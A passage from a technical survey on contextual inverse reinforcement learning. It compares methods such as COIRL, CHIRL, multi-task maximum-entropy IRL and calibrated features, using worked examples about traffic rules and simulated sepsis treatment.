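|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | −0.75 |

The first row resembles the bus and the third resembles the ambulance. The second row rewards collisions, which a real vehicle should avoid, but it forces the learner to produce very different behaviour in different contexts. Every context in the test was a random mixture of the three rows.

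Projected subgradient descent and the ellipsoid method both reached the expert's value on 80 unseen contexts. The ellipsoid method needed more demonstrations despite its better bound, probably because it uses each demonstration once, while the descent method reused all the earlier ones after each new one. Evolution strategies, which estimates a downhill direction by measuring the loss at hundreds of random nearby tables, also beat the ellipsoid method but took far more computation per step.

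In a second test, each algorithm saw every demonstration only once, and exponential weights converged faster than projected subgradient descent. The test suited exponential weights well because the true table had no negative entries and two of its nine entries carried 87% of the total weight. Replacing exact feature expectations with single 40-step demonstrations made little difference to any of the algorithms.

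### Simulated sepsis treatment

The medical simulator is closer to a practical application. Belogolovsky and colleagues built it from the intensive-care records of 5,366 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Eight fixed measurements, such as age, form the context. Each state groups patients whose changing measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, are similar. The actions are 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers derived a "true" table W from the records, computed the best treatment for each patient under it, and used these treatments as the expert's demonstrations.

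They compared COIRL with *behavioural cloning*, which trains a network to copy the expert's action in each state and context without inferring any reward. Behavioural cloning matched the expert almost perfectly on the training patients but did poorly on new ones until it had a large amount of data. After training on few patients, COIRL earned nearly the full true value on both groups, even though it often chose different actions from the expert. This is possible because several treatments can be about equally good.

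Belogolovsky and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a linear reward changes gradually with the context, while the best action can switch abruptly. This makes the reward easier to fit than the policy. In the lane example, if we imagine contexts between the two rules, the reward gap falls gradually from 4.6 to −4.6, but the best lane changes at a single point.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because COIRL also needed much less data than behavioural cloning in a second version of the test, where the true reward also switched abruptly from one form to another at a certain patient age. COIRL used a neural network in this version. Two other causes probably matter in both versions. First, a copied policy that makes one mistake can reach states absent from the demonstrations, where it makes more mistakes. Second, COIRL plans with the simulator's exact transition probabilities,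 whereas behavioural cloning received only a compressed summary of them.

The first version also favours COIRL because the simulated expert was perfectly optimal for a reward of exactly the form COIRL assumes. In a test on real clinicians' records, neither condition is guaranteed, but nobody knows the true reward, so the test can measure only how often the actions match.

### Reusing policies in new contexts

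A learned map gives a reward for a new context immediately, but finding the best policy for that reward can take a long time in a large problem. *Generalised policy improvement* avoids this step by reusing stored policies. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) introduced it for problems where the reward changes but the transition probabilities do not.

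For each stored policy π_j, the computer keeps the feature expectations μ(π_j; s, a) that follow from taking action a in state s and obeying π_j afterwards. These do not depend on the reward. In a new context c, the value of each action under each stored policy is therefore a simple product, cᵀWμ(π_j; s, a). In every state, the new policy takes the action with the highest value under any stored policy:

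π(s) = the action a that maximises max_j cᵀWμ(π_j; s, a).

Barreto and colleagues proved that this policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every starting state if the values are exact. It can be better than all of them because it can follow different policies in different states. For example, a hospital minibus on an urgent trip could drive like the ambulance on an empty road and like the bus in traffic.

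Their own experiments tested the method in a four-room maze where the rewards for picking up objects changed 250 times. It earned more than twice the average return of an earlier technique for reusing policies. In the sepsis simulator, once the training set contained enough patients, reusing the policies from training gave almost the same value as solving each new patient's problem from scratch.

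Belogolovsky and colleagues restate Barreto and colleagues' bound on the loss in terms of contexts. Compared with the best policy for context c, the reused policy loses at most

(2φ_max / (1 − γ)) × min_j ‖c − c_j‖_∞.

φ_max is the maximum, over all states, of the sum of the absolute rewards that the rows of W assign to a state, and ‖c − c_j‖_∞ is the largest difference between matching entries of the two context vectors. If W is right, it is therefore safe to use the stored policies to treat a new patient whose measurements are close to an earlier patient's. If the transition probabilities also change with the context, the stored feature expectations are no longer valid. The learner can still follow the nearest context's policy, but the bound then includes an extra term for the change in dynamics. With 8 context variables, rewards of at most 1 per step and γ = 0.9, that term can make the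 bound roughly ten times larger.

For unordered categories, the distance between contexts carries no information. Suppose that Britain, France and Japan have one-hot contexts, and that stored policies exist for Britain and France. Japan is at distance 1 from both, although its drivers keep left as the British do. The bound then allows a loss of 27.6 for the lane choice, while taking the wrong lane loses only 4.6, so the bound does not rule out either lane. If the Japanese weights were known, the computer would still pick the left lane, because the product cᵀWμ would be higher for the British policy. Barreto and colleagues' original bound reflects this, since it measures the distance between reward weights, which is zero for Britain and Japan.

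But without demonstrations from Japan, the weights for Japan are unknown. No update changes the direction of the Japanese row of W, so it keeps whatever preference it had at the start. If the context instead records which side of the road the law requires, Japan has the same description as Britain, and the learner already has a reward and a policy for it. Success in Japan then depends mostly on how the context is described, and someone has to know in advance that the side of the road is what matters.

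## A modular reward for traffic rules and driving intentions

At a junction, the correct lane depends on both the country and where the driver is going. Two traffic rules and three intentions (straight on, turn left, turn right) make six contexts. With a one-hot encoding, demonstrations of left turns in Calais don't help infer the reward for driving straight on there, although both require keeping right.

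Gao, Hsu and Lee (2022), in the preprint *Context-Hierarchy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a reward learned from data shared between such contexts. Their method, CHIRL, pools demonstrations of left-hand and right-hand driving but uses the context labels to decide which parts of a neural network each demonstration trains.

COIRL's linear map can also share data here if the context vector has five entries, one for each rule and one for each intention. The reward is then the sum of a part for the rule and a part for the intention. CHIRL connects networks instead of adding these parts, so it can also represent effects that arise only from a particular combination of rule and intention.

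### The context graph and its modules

The user of CHIRL first draws a directed acyclic graph of the context variables. For the junction, the traffic rule is on the first level and the intention on the second. Each variable has a network module with a separate set of parameters for each of the variable's values. The rule module therefore comes in two versions, g_L and g_R, and the intention module in three, h_straight, h_left and h_right.

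A context picks out a path through the graph, and the modules along that path form the reward network. For a left turn in Dover, the reward is

r(s, c) = h_left(g_L(s)).

For a left turn in Calais, g_R replaces g_L and h_left stays the same.

The junction needs 2 + 3 = 5 context-specific parameter sets for its 2 × 3 = 6 contexts. That saves only one set, but the number of contexts grows as a product and the number of sets as a sum. A traffic light that can be red or green would raise the totals to 12 contexts and 7 sets. Three variables with ten values each would make 1,000 contexts and 30 sets. (A larger example in the preprint gives a total of 1,250, but its terms add up to 1,230.)

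Even at the junction, each set of parameters in the modular reward is learned from more data. If 60 demonstrations are spread evenly over the six contexts, a separate reward for each context is learned from 10 demonstrations. In the modular reward, each rule's parameters are learned from 30 and each intention's from 20. If the rule has the same effect whatever the intention, tripling the data from 10 to 30 demonstrations cuts the standard error of that effect by a factor of about 1.7.

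Some paths in the graph can also skip a variable. Gao and colleagues suggest that a red light could lead directly to a stopping behaviour, while a green light leads on through the junction.

### One gradient step

CHIRL uses the maximum-entropy gradient, which is expected visits minus observed visits. A simplified reward shows which parameters a demonstration changes. Suppose the car can leave the junction by any of three roads, on the left or right side of that road. The reward is the sum of a rule part, which depends on the side, and an intention part, which depends on the road. If every parameter starts at zero, all six options are equally likely.

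The first demonstration is a left turn in Dover, where the driver takes the left-hand road and keeps to its left side. A gradient step of size 1 then makes these changes:

| Parameter set | Option | Expected | Observed | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule L | Left side | 0.50 | 1 | +0.50 |
| Rule L | Right side | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Turn left | Left-hand road | 0.33 | 1 | +0.67 |
| Turn left | Road ahead | 0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
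| Turn left | Right-hand road | 0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The step does not change the parameters for rule R, driving straight on or turning right, but it still affects contexts other than the demonstrated one. When driving straight on in Dover, the model now picks the lawful side 73% of the time instead of 50%. When turning left in Calais, it picks the correct road 58% of the time instead of 33%, but still chooses the side at random. Nothing changes for driving straight on in Calais.

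In the full network, the same parameter sets change, but their updates are no longer independent. The gradient passes back through the intention module to reach the rule module, so the update to g_L depends on the current weights of h_left. The two modules therefore adapt to each other during training, and modules that never trained together may work poorly when combined.

### The junction grid

Gao and colleagues first tested driving on a 32-by-32 grid. The vehicle can stay put or move one cell in any of eight directions. The true reward is 0 for driving in the correct lane, −10 for driving in the wrong lane, −5 for mounting the central divider, and +1 for getting through the junction.

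They compared CHIRL with three other methods. MaxEnt is the original maximum-entropy method with a linear reward, and DeepIRL replaces the linear reward with one neural network. The third, HIRL, learns a nearly independent reward for each context. It is adapted from *HIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016), which divides a task into sub-tasks by looking for transitions that recur across demonstrations. The adapted version receives the contexts instead of finding them.

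All three baselines received the context labels, so this comparison tests how a reward should use the context. The earlier comparison with pooled AIRL tested whether having the context helps.

The measure was the expected value difference (EVD), the true reward lost by following the optimal policy for the learned reward. CHIRL had a lower EVD than MaxEnt and DeepIRL, and its learned reward closely matched the true one. DeepIRL distinguished left-hand from right-hand driving but confused turns with driving straight.

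MaxEnt did badly throughout, possibly because the context labels entered its linear reward only as extra features. Such features add the same amount to every cell in a given context, so they cannot change the vehicle's choices. For context to affect those choices, a linear reward needs products of context and state features, as in COIRL. Gao and colleagues did not compare CHIRL with COIRL, so their results do not show how much of CHIRL's advantage a linear map with five context entries could have matched.

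The modular reward had a small advantage over separate rewards, and Gao and colleagues remark that this advantage begins to appear only in this task. Their simpler navigation task had one context variable, so each context had its own parameter set and the modular design was nearly the same as separate rewards.

The junction's true reward also splits easily into modules. The −10 depends on the rule, the −5 on neither the rule nor the intention, and the +1 presumably on whether the vehicle leaves by the intended road. A reward in which the rule and the intention interacted more would have been a harder test.

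### The taxi task

The taxi task has a deeper graph. A taxi on a five-by-five grid must collect a passenger at one of four terminals and deliver the passenger to another. The reward is −1 for each action, −10 for trying to pick up or set down in the wrong place, and +20 for a successful delivery. The state consists of the taxi's cell, the passenger's location (a terminal or the taxi itself) and the destination, which gives 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states.

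The context is the current sub-task: getting the passenger, putting the passenger down, or navigating to a terminal. A trip passes through several contexts, but the learner is given the sub-tasks, so it can split each demonstration by sub-task.

Once the task is divided, each sub-task needs only part of the state, a simplification Gao and colleagues call *state abstraction*. Getting the passenger does not depend on the destination, and navigating does not depend on the passenger. Getting then needs 125 states, putting needs 100 and navigating needs 25. Getting and putting also treat a whole drive to a terminal as one action.

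CHIRL had a lower EVD than MaxEnt and DeepIRL and took much less time to train than DeepIRL. Its advantage over separate rewards, in both EVD and training time, was clearer than at the junction. To find out why, Gao and colleagues trained a version of CHIRL without state abstraction, which had to solve a 500-state problem for every sub-task. Both versions learned good rewards with at least 64 demonstrations, so the main benefit of abstraction was faster training. Separate rewards took longer to train and needed more demonstrations to reach the same quality, which Gao and colleagues attribute to the lack of data sharing.

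Enlarging the grid to 20 by 20 increased the full problem to 8,000 states, but navigation needed only 400. CHIRL's training time rose slowly and its lead over learning separate rewards widened, while DeepIRL still failed to find a suitable reward.

The taxi results are weaker evidence for modular networks than the junction results because someone also had to specify CHIRL's sub-tasks and which parts of the state were irrelevant to each. DeepIRL had the context labels but still had to plan in the full state space.

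### Driving in the CARLA simulator

The largest experiment used CARLA, an urban driving simulator. The network takes a 256-by-256-pixel top-down image of the area around the car and produces a reward for each cell of a 64-by-64 grid. A planner solves the driving problem on that grid. The difference between expected and observed visits in each cell then passes back through the modules for the current context.

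Nobody knows the true reward in this experiment, so Gao and colleagues compared paths rather than rewards. Their main measure, the modified Hausdorff distance, averages the distance from each point on one path to the nearest point on the other, repeats this in the opposite direction, and keeps the larger average. They also report the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations, and lower values are better for both measures.

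| Reward | Path error, full routes | Path error, intersections | Neg. log-likelihood, full routes | Neg. log-likelihood, intersections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network (DeepIRL) | 0.713 m | 2.248 m | 12.548 | 12.809 |
| Separate for each context (HIRL) | 0.542 m | 0.434 m | 12.332 | 11.998 |
| Modular (CHIRL) | 0.440 m | 0.234 m | 12.115 | 11.808 |

At intersections, the single network's path was off by 2.248 m on average, more than half the width of a typical lane. Giving each context its own reward reduced the error to 0.434 m, and the modular reward cut that by nearly half, to 0.234 m. The first step accounts for 90% of the total improvement. The standard deviations for the last two errors were 0.012 m and 0.009 m, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

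The single network's large error is surprising, because a big enough network with the context label as an input could represent all the rewards. The label may have had little influence because the input also included an image of nearly 200,000 numbers. *Learning to Drive Anywhere* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found a similar but smaller effect when training one driving policy on camera data from 11 cities, of which only Singapore drives on the left. Without the city as an input, the policy's predicted positions were off by 1.16 m on average. Appending the city to the other inputs reduced this error only to 1.14 m, while a module that used the city to reweight the image features reduced it to 1.09 m. The policy learned by imitation, not IRL, but the result supports the idea that a network makes better use of a context when the context controls how it processes the scene.

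Zhu and colleagues also tested driving in CARLA, with one town modified for left-hand traffic and another given more aggressive pedestrians and vehicles. Their policy scored 0.50 on a measure that combines route completion with penalties for infractions, compared with 0.36 for a policy that did not know the region. That difference combines the benefit of having the context with the benefit of a better architecture. Gao and colleagues' comparison separates the two.

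A small path error shows that the learned reward reproduces the demonstrated routes, but it does not measure timing. A car can follow the right path with zero error while driving too fast or failing to stop for a pedestrian. Gao and colleagues did not report collisions or the share of time spent in the wrong lane.

They also limited CHIRL to problems with a finite set of states, such as the 64-by-64 grid, and named continuous motion as future work. Two of the three researchers took up that problem later in 2022 in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022). Their method plans a limited number of steps ahead instead of solving the whole problem, and matches short stretches of each demonstration. It earned 86% of the expert's return with a simulated ant that has 111 state variables, and 40% in a car-racing game played from images. It has no context variable, so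 it does not replace CHIRL.

### Combinations missing from the training data

Modules could be most useful for a combination of traffic rule and intention that is missing from the demonstrations. If the data include every intention in Dover but no left turns in Calais, connecting g_R to h_left still gives a reward for left turns in Calais. Gao and colleagues don't report testing this, either on the junction grid or in CARLA.

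Gao and colleagues illustrate the learned CARLA rewards for two traffic rules and four intentions: following the lane, going straight, turning left and turning right. These combine into eight contexts but need only six context-specific parameter sets, one for each rule and each intention. The imitation-learning experiments in *CARLA* (2017) used the same four intentions as commands, which drivers supplied while recording, much as they would use turn signals. Gao and colleagues report collecting data in various towns and on various paths, but do not break the demonstrations down by rule and intention. The results therefore show that modules help with combinations like those in the data, but not whether they help with new ones.

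When the reward is a sum of a rule part and an intention part, the missing reward follows from the other three:

r(Calais, left) = r(Calais, straight) + r(Dover, left) − r(Dover, straight).

The formula works for choosing a lane and an exit road. It can fail for giving way, because a left turn crosses the oncoming traffic in Calais but not in Dover. If the reward for waiting depends only on the rule and the intention, the driver has no need to wait in any of the other three contexts, so the formula predicts no need to wait in the fourth. The problem disappears if the features record whether an oncoming car is in the way, or if the intentions are "turn across traffic" and "turn without crossing it" instead of "left" and "right". A Dover left turn is then the mirror image of a Calais right turn. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) uses the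 same symmetry without modules, adapting a steering model from US to Australian roads by pretraining it on mirrored US data.

Networks connected in sequence can represent such interactions, but the training data then does not determine the missing reward. Since h_left was trained only on the output of g_L, it may rely on features that g_R produces differently or not at all.

*Learning Modular Neural Network Policies for Multi-Task and Multi-Robot Transfer* (Devin, Gupta and colleagues, 2016) describes this problem in robot policies that had one module for each robot and one for each task. The paper did test new combinations, and found that with only about three robots and three tasks, the modules overfitted to the pairs they had trained in. A robot module could use different parts of its input for different tasks instead of learning one common format. To counter this, the paper limited how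 many numbers one module passes to the next and used dropout, which switches off random units during training. The junction has even fewer values, so the same risk applies.

If any one of the six combinations is withheld, its intention is demonstrated under only one rule. *Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a similar test, in which one element of the robot tasks appeared in only one training task. The agents performed well in training but failed on new tasks that contained the element. When the 224 training tasks and 32 test tasks were chosen at random, a modular architecture transferred some of its skills to the new tasks. These agents learned policies from recorded data with known rewards, so the result may not carry over to IRL, but it suggests that one demonstrated combination per value is too few.

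*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) is the closest later work in IRL. Gui, Doshi and Banerjee call a new pairing of two factors *source-supported* if each factor appears somewhere in the training data, as is the case for the missing Calais left turn. Their factors are the dynamics, such as friction, and the goal, such as a target speed. Two networks describe each state, one for each factor. Training pushes the goal network to give similar descriptions of expert behaviour whatever the dynamics, and the dynamics network to do the same whatever the goal. The reward is the sum of two scores, one for each factor, that measure how closely the current state resembles expert behaviour with the same value of that factor.

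In simulated robot tasks, this method earned higher returns on unseen pairings than the methods Gui and colleagues compared it with. It needs labels for both factors and for the stage of the task, plus a few expert states from the new pairing. For the Calais left turn, those states would be a few recorded positions from the missing manoeuvre itself. The experiments therefore support recombining factors when a few expert states from the new context are available, but not building a reward entirely from old factors. They also do not cover two factors that both change the reward, as the traffic rule and the intention do.

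### Errors in the graph and the labels

CHIRL takes the graph as given. If a context variable is missing from the graph, a module learns a single reward pooled across that variable's values. Zhu and colleagues mention that drivers may turn right at a red light in San Francisco but not in New York City, although people drive on the right in both cities. If the graph includes only the side of the road and the intention, the reward has the same parameters in both cities. If the image also doesn't reveal the city, the fitted driver turns right on red equally often in both.

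Sharing part of the reward across manoeuvres spreads the effects of wrong labels. Suppose the Dover data contain equal numbers of the three manoeuvres, but 30% of the trips labelled as Dover left turns come from Calais. If each manoeuvre has its own reward, the reward gap between the two sides of the road falls from 4.6 to 0.8 for left turns and stays at 4.6 for the other two. If all three share a single rule part, 10% of the data used to fit it are wrong, and the gap falls to 2.1 for every manoeuvre. The shared reward is therefore better for left turns but worse for the other two manoeuvres. A driver following it would use the wrong side of the road on about 11% of Dover trips, even for manoeuvres whose labels were all correct.

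Gao and colleagues did not test CHIRL with a wrong graph or wrong labels. The country is easy to record correctly, but an intention can be harder to label when a driver signals a turn and then drives straight. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) removes the need for task labels by inferring a task variable for the whole demonstration and a skill for each step, but it has to discover the contexts that CHIRL is given.

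## Separating what changes with context from what stays the same

A driver who crosses from Dover to Calais changes lanes but still wants to avoid collisions and arrive on time. CHIRL's modules can share such aims between contexts, but they don't show which part of the reward holds everywhere. Other methods write that separation into the formula for the reward. The simplest one adds a context term to a common reward:

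r(s, a, c) = r₀(s, a) + d_c(s, a).

For the driver, r₀ penalises collisions, and d_c favours the left lane by 4.6 in Dover and the right lane by 4.6 in Calais. Because r₀ is the same in both towns, trips in Dover also show how much the driver dislikes collisions in Calais.

The demonstrations alone do not determine how to divide the reward between r₀ and d_c. If r₀ favoured the left lane by 4.6 everywhere, d_c could be zero in Dover and favour the right lane by 9.2 in Calais, and the predictions would be identical. Choosing between the two divisions requires another assumption, usually that the context terms are small. The sum of their squares is 42 for the first division and 85 for the second, so penalising that sum favours the first.

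### Pulling each context towards the mean

Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply this penalty to reward weights. Each context has its own weights θ_c, and the fit pulls them towards θ̄, the average over all contexts. For a context with n demonstrations, the fit maximises

log-likelihood of the demonstrations − ½λ‖θ_c − θ̄‖²,

which has the gradient

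n × (observed features − expected features) − λ(θ_c − θ̄).

This is the maximum-entropy gradient plus a term of strength λ that pulls each context's weights toward the mean. Adding the term amounts to assuming that the weights are normally distributed around the mean with variance 1/λ. An earlier Bayesian approach also treated the shape of that distribution as unknown, but *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) describes the resulting inference as intractable even for toy problems.

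In the lane example, the mean of the two countries' weights is zero, so the penalty pulls both towards indifference. With λ = 1 and ten trips per country, the fitted gap is 1.6 instead of 4.6, and the fitted driver takes the lawful lane 83% of the time. With 100 trips per country, the gap is 3.1 and the figure is 96%. The pull matters less as data accumulate. (In the gradient that Gleave and Habryka print, the first term is an average over demonstrations, so the pull would never fade.)

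The experiment used a nine-by-nine grid with five types of cell: dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. One reward favoured silver, another gold and a third both, while the weights on dirt, grass and lava never changed. The learner received 1,000 demonstrations for each of two rewards and between one and 100 for the remaining one, the target. It reached a near-optimal policy in all five runs after two demonstrations of the target reward. Fitting the target reward alone took at least 50 demonstrations, even in the best run. A single reward fitted to all the data did well when the target favoured both metals, but never earned a positive return when the target favoured only one.

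The strength of the pull, λ, mattered most when data were scarce. Of the three values tested, the middle one (λ = 0.1) gave the highest and most consistent returns. At λ = 1 the results varied widely between runs. Gleave and Habryka suspect this happened because the fit depended too heavily on the other two contexts. After 20 demonstrations, all three values worked well. But the task suited the method, because the rewards for three of the five cell types were the same across contexts and no preference reversed.

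Penalising differences in weights is less useful for neural networks, where a small change in some parameters can greatly alter the reward. Gleave and Habryka instead tried to learn a starting network that could be adapted to each context with a few demonstrations. This approach worked in a simulated car task when the goal stayed on one side, but failed when the side varied between episodes, because the underlying adversarial IRL method could not reliably learn that task even from 100 demonstrations.

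### When the rare context is the exception

Suppose that nine left-hand countries supply thousands of trips each, which keep their weights near 4.6 in favour of the left lane, while Calais supplies only a few trips. Let λ be 1. With no trips from Calais, the fit gives it the same weight and predicts that drivers there keep left 99% of the time. After five trips, all on the right, it still predicts the left lane 69% of the time. The Calais reward starts to favour the right lane, which is the lawful one there, only after nine such trips. If Calais were fitted separately, one trip would be enough.

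The error travels mostly in one direction. Calais also pulls on the other nine countries, but they have enough data to resist.

A better λ would solve most of the problem. Setting λ = 1 assumes a standard deviation of 1 between countries, but the true value is about 2.8, which corresponds to λ = 0.13. With that λ, two trips are enough. But anyone who had seen only the nine left-hand countries would have estimated almost no variation and chosen a very large λ. Using a separate λ for each feature would also help, since it could keep the collision weight nearly equal across countries while letting the lane weight vary.

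### Norms that the context switches on

A household robot should respect privacy when entering a bathroom, but the same norm has no bearing on the kitchen. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, give each norm its own reward R_k and let the context decide how much it counts:

r(s, c) = Σₖ αₖ(s, c) Rₖ(s).

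The activations αₖ are non-negative and sum to 1, and R₀ is the reward for the task itself. A neural network learns the activations, while the rewards are learned in the fit. For the driver, the norms are "keep left" and "keep right". In Dover the activations might be ½ for reaching the destination, ½ for keeping left and 0 for keeping right. With an activation of ½, the "keep left" reward must favour the left lane by 9.2 to produce the usual gap of 4.6.

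Because the activations sum to 1, activating one norm can reduce the weight on another. If a norm about pedestrians became active and each of the three active rewards had a weight of one third, the lane gap would fall to 3.1, and the driver would break the lane rule about four times as often. The network could avoid this by taking the pedestrian norm's weight from the task reward alone.

Like COIRL, this method avoids the extra computation that comes with enlarging the state. Guo and colleagues simulated a waiter robot on a 225-cell map, where each guest may or may not want service, so five guests give 32 possible contexts. By their formula, the computation per iteration would be proportional to (225 × 32)² if the context were part of the state. With six separate rewards, it is proportional to 6 × 225², which is about 170 times less. The method's measured running time grew linearly with the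 number of guests, while those of three standard IRL methods grew exponentially.

In a second simulation, a supply car had to meet a marathon runner at stops where the runner was resting and avoid the other stops. With five stops and 500 computer-generated demonstrations, the method learned to help more reliably than Bayesian IRL, the only baseline fast enough to run at that size. To save computation, the fit adds up the value of each norm as if that norm alone applied from then on, so it cannot account for the delay that serving one guest causes another.

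### Features whose importance varies

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, start from a different idea of what stays the same. A robot arm can pass over a cold stove but should keep away from a hot one. The owner's wish for safety is the same in both cases, but distance from the stove matters more when the stove is hot. In its simplest form, this gives

r(s, a, c) = Σᵢ θᵢ mᵢ(c) φᵢ(s, a),

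where θᵢ is a fixed preference about feature i and mᵢ(c) ≥ 0 is the feature's importance in context c. With a single "left lane" feature, this formula cannot describe the lane example, because importance can reduce a preference to nothing but cannot reverse it. It needs separate features for the left and right lanes, each of which matters in only one country.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues use a more flexible version, the *calibrated feature* φ′ᵢ. This is a small neural network that takes a feature's original value and the whole state, including the context, and returns a reshaped value between 0 and 1. The reward is usually a weighted sum of these values. Such a network could turn a "left lane" feature into a "lawful lane" feature. It also learns which parts of the state act as context.

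To train it, the researchers use a *contextual feature query*. A person sees two states and chooses the one that better respects a named feature, or answers that they are equal. The lane-choice model applied to pairs of states, known as the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability of choosing the first state as

P = exp φ′(s₁) / (exp φ′(s₁) + exp φ′(s₂)).

The loss for one answer is −y log P − (1 − y) log(1 − P), where y is 1 for the first state, 0 for the second and ½ for "equal".

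For example, a person compares keeping left in Dover with keeping left in Calais and says that Dover better respects the lane rule. If the network gives both states the same value, the loss is 0.69. If training raises Dover's value to 2 above that of Calais, the loss falls to 0.13. (The rescaling to between 0 and 1 comes afterwards.) The person then compares keeping left in Dover by day and by night and answers "equal". For this answer, the loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two values match, and rises to 1.13 if they differ by 2. This trains the network not to let darkness affect the value. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues give "equal" answers ten times the weight of the others.

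In the second stage, the person says which of two states they prefer overall. The same comparison model then fits the weights θ.

### The tenfold saving

The researchers tested the method on three simulated tasks in which a robot arm carries a block, a cup or a utensil over a table. The block's weight, the cup's fullness and the utensil's sharpness change the importance of features such as height above the table or distance from a person. The heat of a nearby stove matters in all three tasks.

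The main baseline trained one shared network on 10, 25 or 50 different rewards at once, so that it might learn the effects of context. Another version trained on a single reward. Every method received 100 training queries when the context affected one feature and 300 when it affected all three. The test measured how accurately each method then learned ten new rewards from simulated preferences.

Calibrated features reached the same accuracy with about a tenth as many preference queries, and were up to 15% more accurate after five to ten queries. The advantage was smaller when the context affected all three features.

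The tenfold figure leaves out the training queries. If each new reward takes ten preference queries instead of 100, adding the 100 training queries brings the totals for one new reward to 110 and 200, which is less than a twofold saving. For ten new rewards, the totals are 200 and 1,100. The test conditions also favored the method. The true rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, as the method assumes, and in the one-feature test, the method was given the feature that the context affected. The baseline with 50 rewards had only two training queries for each reward.

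In the study with people, 12 participants each answered 100 queries about a utensil's distance from a person and 100 about its distance from a stove. They rated every calibrated feature above the uncalibrated one, even when it was calibrated with only 25 queries. Ratings improved at 50 queries and then levelled off. Six participants had roughly the same preference about distance from a person, while the other six described five variations. How context changes a feature's importance may therefore differ from person to person, which would limit how far people can share calibrated features. The study measured whether participants thought the robot had understood them, but did not learn a full reward from their answers.

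Discrete contexts may be easier for this method than continuous ones. In the simulations, the learned features did not capture that distance from the stove is irrelevant when the stove is off. The stove's heat was a random number between 0 and 1, so a stove that was completely off almost never appeared. The participants saw only a few fixed levels of heat and sharpness, and the researchers found no such failure there. A traffic rule with two values should be closer to what the participants saw.

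### From comparisons to demonstrations

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues learned only from comparisons, though they say the framework could be adapted to demonstrations. The second stage would be easy to convert by replacing the ordinary features in the maximum-entropy gradient with calibrated ones. The computation would take longer because each update would require solving the planning problem, whereas comparing two states requires no planning.

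The first stage is harder to convert because a demonstration does not isolate one feature. The driver's choices reveal only the product of preference and importance. For example, a gap of 4.6 could come from a preference of 4.6 and an importance of 1, or from a preference of 9.2 and an importance of ½. One solution is to keep the contextual feature queries and use demonstrations only to learn θ.

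Another option is to record several drivers in the same contexts. If preferences are fixed and only importance varies with context, a driver who cares twice as much as another about the distance to the car in front should do so in both dry and wet weather. This pattern could be used to separate preferences from importance when fitting the model, and the data could also show that it doesn't hold.

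### Driving costs that depend on the road

*Fine-Grained Driving Behavior Prediction via Context-Aware Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Nishi and Shimosaka, 2020) fitted a reward that depends on the weather, the time of day, the width of the road and the direction of traffic. It used data from 141 km of real driving to predict how drivers slow down on residential roads where a pedestrian might appear. The reward is multilinear, or linear in each input when the others stay fixed. COIRL's cᵀWφ(s) is the simplest example, with one context vector. Adding more context vectors lets the reward represent combinations, such as extra caution on a narrow road at night. The model predicted defensive driving even in situations absent from its training data.

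In *Planning on the fast lane*, Rosbach, Li and colleagues (2020) go further by letting a network set new reward weights each time the car plans its next movement, as in *Driving Style Encoder*. Weights that change too freely can make the car abandon a manoeuvre halfway through, so a second network sets the next reward to a weighted average of recent ones. The demonstrations came from a hand-tuned planner on a simulated oval track, so the results don't show how well the method fits human drivers. Letting the weights depend on everything the car sees also makes the reward harder to interpret, because a change in weights may reflect either a real change in priorities or a feature left out of the reward.

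Recent work on driving suggests that much of what changes between countries is local knowledge. In *GeoDrive-Bench*, Ma, Xiao and Jiang (2026) tested nine vision-language models, which process images and text, on 5,053 questions about road scenes in six countries. They selected questions by keeping each scene fixed and substituting other countries' rules to check whether the answer depended on the country. In the open models, most errors that differed by country came from not knowing the local rule rather than from misreading the scene. Supplying the rule fixed much of the problem, but supplying the wrong country's rule made the answers much worse. One of their examples is turning right at a red light, which is generally legal in the US and China but illegal in Japan, Singapore and the UK. That comparison mixes two differences, since people in the last three countries also drive on the left.

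The opposite approach keeps the reward the same everywhere and changes only the map and traffic. Wang and colleagues adapted their Singapore policy to Boston by letting simulated cars practise together on Boston's map. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for a collision or leaving the road, with no term for the side of the road. Failures fell from 63.3% to 13.6%, and in the episode that had ended in a head-on crash, the adapted cars kept right. They probably learned to do so because the other cars' routes made the left dangerous. If so, the lane rule comes from the dynamics, and the reward doesn't need to depend on context. This approach works for conventions that are dangerous to break in traffic, but on an empty road a collision penalty gives the driver little reason to choose either side.

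### Rule as reward or rule as constraint

So far, breaking the lane rule has carried a price, which the driver weighs against everything else. The law instead forbids one lane. A *constrained* model keeps the driver's other aims in the reward and limits violations separately:

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ k_c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ b.

Here k_c is 1 for an action that the rule of context c forbids and 0 otherwise, and b is the amount of violation allowed. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers k_c from demonstrations. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) review the field in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

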